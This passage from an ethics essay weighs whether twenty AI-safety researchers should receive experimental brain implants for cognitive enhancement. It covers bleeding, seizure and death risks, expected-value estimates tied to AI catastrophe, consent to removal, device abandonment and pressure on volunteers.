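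However, two leads may be far too few. Benson-Tilsen thinks that useful new links between brain areas would take more than a million connections. At Cheyuo and colleagues' rate of 1.6% per lead, even four leads would raise each person's risk of bleeding to about 6%, and the chance of at least one bleed in the group to about 72%. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) also warns that results from deep brain stimulation cannot establish the rate of harm from BCIs. But there is little other evidence, since the review it cites found only 67 people with implants in long-term BCI trials from 1998 to 2023.

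*Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) reports that three of the trial's 14 participants had seizures. Two, who both had earlier brain injuries, had them four days after surgery. The third, who had survived a stroke, had been taking part for more than 18 months when his family found him unresponsive one morning. He recovered, but doctors never found the cause. All three had brain damage before the trial, so the rate among healthy volunteers is probably much lower.

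A small loss of mental ability could matter a great deal to people who reason for a living. *Cognitive and Emotional Mapping With SEEG* mentions two studies that raised the possibility that electrodes on both sides of the brain impair memory even when the operation goes well. Nobody has yet designed a prospective study to look for such effects.

The 0.4% risk of death is within the range that doctors accept for living organ donors, but the risk of a permanent deficit alone exceeds Resnik's 1% limit. At this level of risk, a defender of the study hardly needs premise 5, since many people who want an upper limit on risk would accept this much danger for a sufficiently valuable result. It is harder to determine whether the study's result would be valuable enough.

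### What the study might contribute

The formula for a study's expected value multiplies five factors. Evidence about most of them is so scarce that their estimates have to be wide ranges, and the ranges here are guesses.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 1% | 20% |
| Probability that the implant clearly improves reasoning | 0.1% | 5% |
| Probability that people use the result in time | 1% | 20% |
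| Share of the risk this removes | 0.001% | 1% |
| Size of the loss | 8 billion lives | 8 billion lives |

The study would save 0.008 lives in expectation using all the low figures and 160,000 using all the high ones. The operations would kill 0.08 volunteers on average, which is ten times the low estimate of lives saved. The high estimate is two million times the expected number of deaths.

Premise 1 is plausible here, because even a 1% chance of losing everyone is a serious threat. Premise 2 is harder to defend. A defender can point out that the high figures dominate the expected value, since even a 1% chance that they are right is worth 1,600 lives. But the research could also increase the risk, for instance if enhanced people sped up the development of AI, and a 1% chance of an equally large harm would cancel out the 1,600 lives. The defender therefore needs a reason to think the good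 outcome is more likely than the bad one, and the size of the catastrophe does not provide one.

The estimated probability that the implant works should also be low. Markus Ploesser, who co-wrote a review of the ethics of these technologies, told Kusterbeck (*Ethical Debate over Research on Enhancement of Brain Function*, 2024) that there is little robust evidence of long-term cognitive gains. The study might also miss a real improvement. If the researchers compared only the final scores of two groups of ten, they would need a difference of about 20 IQ points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would probably miss a gain of five points.

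What enhanced researchers would add is also less clear than it was a few years ago. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If AI can outpace leading mathematicians on a problem like that, making twenty people slightly cleverer may add little, since an organisation that wants more problem-solving can run more copies of an AI without operating on anyone.

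Proponents of enhancement reply, with good reason, that trustworthy judgement is scarcer than raw ability. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's assessment of it, but no such check exists for a claim that a superhuman AI will have the goals its makers intend. *Why would making humans smarter help?* expresses the hope that enhanced people would still make plenty of mistakes but no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields.

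If the aim is better judgement, an intelligence test is the wrong way to measure success. The team could give volunteers arguments from unfamiliar fields, some with hidden flaws, and ask how confident they are that each one is sound. About 90% of the arguments they rate as 90% likely to be sound should be sound. This would be a sensible test, but someone could do well on it and still misjudge a theory of alignment. It is also unclear where a surgeon should place an electrode to make someone less overconfident. Practice with quick feedback might reduce overconfidence as much, and Yudkowsky's idea of using brain scanners to train people out of rationalising would at least avoid surgery.

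### A safer order

The team could start with animals, move on to patients who need electrodes anyway, and operate on healthy people last. Animal studies could show how much tissue the leads damage and how hard they are to remove, but not whether the implant improves someone's judgement about AI. Willing epilepsy patients could help test that by doing reasoning tests with and without stimulation while their temporary electrodes are in place, so they would not need another operation.

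People with memory loss after a brain injury might come next. Erler and Müller describe a US military programme that develops implants to restore such patients' memory. For healthy soldiers, the same agency has looked for brain-computer interfaces that need little or no surgery. Erler and Müller call this a perfectly sensible way to minimise risk.

Results from patients have limits. Doctors put epilepsy electrodes where they expect to find the source of the seizures, which may be the wrong place for improving reasoning. An injured brain may also respond differently from a healthy one. Somebody would eventually have to test the implant on healthy people, and the dispute is about when to do so.

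Even medical brain implants are still at an early stage. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 China approved the first invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use, a device that helps paralysed people with hand movements. In the United States, Neuralink has permission to start its pivotal trial, but Silverman notes that even a successful trial would not automatically let the company sell its implant. Neither device is meant to improve reasoning, so the study on twenty researchers would skip the patient stage.

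Skipping trials in patients would save time but would also mean testing a cruder device. Suppose that an immediate study has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance that a success would be used in time, while a study that follows trials in patients has a 3% chance of success and a 10% chance that a success would be used in time. The safer order then has a 0.3% chance of producing something useful in time, compared with 0.2% for the immediate study, so it is better even if we ignore the danger to the volunteers. Other numbers would reverse this, but the burden is on the defender to provide them, so premise 3 fails as things stand.

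### Agreeing to a changed mind

Premise 4 would be unusually hard to defend even if the defender could repair the others. Zhao and Lin ask whether someone who validly agreed before surgery to have an implant removed later is still bound by that agreement after coming to depend on the implant. They discuss Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. She had not chosen to have it removed, and described losing it as losing a part of herself.

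Zhao and Lin conclude that the original consent can be valid without settling whether a surgeon may remove the device. They recommend asking participants again at regular intervals. Their argument relies on the debatable idea that a device can become part of its user's mind, but the advice is sound without it, because a surgeon should not open someone's skull against her present wishes on the basis of a form she signed two years earlier.

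The problem is stranger in an enhancement study, because the implant is supposed to change the volunteer's judgement. Suppose a volunteer says after a year that she thinks more clearly and wants to keep the implant. Her answer could reflect the intended improvement or just a side effect. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil et al., 2025) describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator did nothing for her symptoms but made her much happier, and who asked to have it left on.

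Some changes are clearly harmful. One patient in their review, who had an experimental implant for depression, attempted suicide after the operation and reported a new sense of detachment from the self. An implant might also impair a volunteer's capacity to decide whether to keep it. Vooijs and colleagues found that researchers had rarely done a thorough psychological assessment before surgery, which makes such changes hard to interpret. The team would need to do this assessment for every volunteer and get the opinion of someone who knew the volunteer well before the operation.

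A volunteer might also come out of the operation with less interest in AI safety. She would have the right to change careers, but the study would then have removed from the field one of the researchers it was meant to improve.

Volunteers could stop taking the tests at any time, but leaving the study would not undo the operation. According to *Defining Surgical Terminology and Risk for Brain Computer Interface Technologies*, removal can be substantially riskier than implantation because tissue sticks to the device. BrainGate surgeons removed electrode arrays from five people who had finished the trial. In one person, a small piece of brain tissue came away with the array. In another, the surgeon thought it unsafe to remove the full length of two wires, and a later scan suggested that a fragment might remain. Neither person seemed to be harmed. If removal carried the same 2.9% risk of bleeding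 as implantation, the combined risk of bleeding from both operations would be 5.7%.

Valid consent is still possible, as it is for kidney donors, who can't reverse their decision after the operation. But researchers usually tell volunteers that they may withdraw at any time, and here they would have to explain that a volunteer could still be in danger after leaving the study.

### When the maker stops supporting the implant

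More than 350 people received the Argus II, an implant that gave some vision to blind people. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* reports that its maker, Second Sight, began phasing it out in 2019 and then nearly collapsed financially. Sandberg writes in *Your eyes will be discontinued* that users could no longer get upgrades or replace broken parts. One user, Ross Doerr, said on Science Friday that "lifetime support" had turned out to mean "the life of the company making the promise".

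Researchers have paid little attention to the abandonment of neurological devices. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a review of 734 articles, of which only seven were relevant. The review group then agreed on a definition of abandonment, which includes failing to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's stated lifetime. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch review committees, concludes that how much they discuss removing implants affects the conditions they set, and so the harm that participants may suffer. Before the study on the twenty researchers starts, a committee could require the sponsor to set aside enough money for years of care and for every removal.

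Money would not make up for everything a volunteer could lose if her implant failed. Xing and colleagues describe a Dutch woman with ALS who used an implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Then her control of it became unreliable, although nobody could find a technical fault. A healthy volunteer whose implant stopped working could still speak, but by then she might have taken on work that she could not do without it.

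### Pressure on people who think the world is at stake

Ploesser advises committees to look for "subtle coercion", since people may feel that they need an enhancement to keep up professionally. The pressure would be worse if an AI safety organisation tested the implant on its own staff. An employee who refused might seem less committed than her colleagues and, if the implant worked, less useful. Outside recruiters could approach people at several organisations without telling the employers whom they had asked. Employers would probably notice the surgical scars of those who took part, but they wouldn't know who had refused.

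Belief in the catastrophe is a more difficult problem. It can distort how people see the risk, though it doesn't coerce them any more than believing a child is in the building coerces a firefighter. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone may feel that a 0.4% risk from surgery hardly matters, because she thinks she probably won't live to old age anyway.

This is a mistake. Even with all the high figures in the estimate, the study lowers her chance of dying in the catastrophe by only 1 in 50,000, while the operation has a 1 in 250 chance of killing her, 200 times as high. She would be making a sacrifice for other people, not protecting herself. These volunteers may know a lot about AI without being good judges of neurosurgery, so an assessor could ask each of them to explain this comparison in their own words. Someone who insisted on having nothing to lose would not be ready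 to consent.

Social pressure could come from friends as well as employers. If several people in a close-knit group have volunteered to help save the world, the next person may be embarrassed to ask how likely the implant is to work. Talking privately with a neurosurgeon who has doubts about the study, and then waiting a few months, would make it easier to refuse.

### A deadlier implant and a suicidal volunteer

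Now suppose the implant has a 10% risk of death. The team should expect two of the twenty volunteers to die, and the chance of at least one death is 88%. Premise 3 is the first to fail for someone who accepts the high estimates of the study's value. An implant that kills one person in ten has a serious flaw, which researchers should identify by studying animals. The team would also be risking the lives of people whose work it considers vital.

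Premise 5 would matter only if there were no time for that, and if the volunteers understood the danger and still wanted to go ahead. A 10% risk is 20 times the highest estimate for living organ donors, so the defender could no longer rely on the comparison with them. Someone who thinks consent has limits could then reject the study even after accepting everything else.

In the other variation, the risk of death is again 0.4%, but one of the volunteers is suicidal. If we grant the first three premises, premise 4 fails unless a careful assessment shows that she can consent. Because the operation is unlikely to kill her, she is more likely to be volunteering in the false hope that it will cure her depression than because she wants to die. The team should ask her again after she has recovered. It would also have a practical reason to choose someone else, because brain stimulation can affect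 mood, which would probably put her in more danger than the other volunteers.

### Where a defender could still disagree

In Kusterbeck's article, the research consultant Lindsay McNair mentions the most conservative approach, which is that no risk is reasonable when there is nothing to treat or cure, but adds that committees must also consider people's right to decide for themselves. A defender of the argument from catastrophe can reasonably reject this approach, because it would also rule out the London challenge trial and the first tests of many drugs.

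The defender could also accept the safer order but want to move through it faster. If stimulating a particular brain area made epilepsy patients much better at spotting flawed arguments, waiting for a full patient trial might take years and add little, and a small study on healthy volunteers would be much easier to justify. Reasonable people could disagree about when to start, given a 0.4% risk of death.

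A more basic disagreement is about uncertainty. The geometric midpoint of the range for the study's value is about 36 lives, or nearly two for each volunteer. Society lets a healthy person take a similar risk to give one patient part of their liver, so a defender who trusts the midpoint can ask why a researcher may not take it to save two people. Miller and Joffe would answer that the transplant will almost certainly help, whereas the estimate of two lives is a guess that might be wrong by a factor of thousands, and the study might even lead to more deaths. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved will not be convinced, but would still have to explain why 36 is a better guess than zero.
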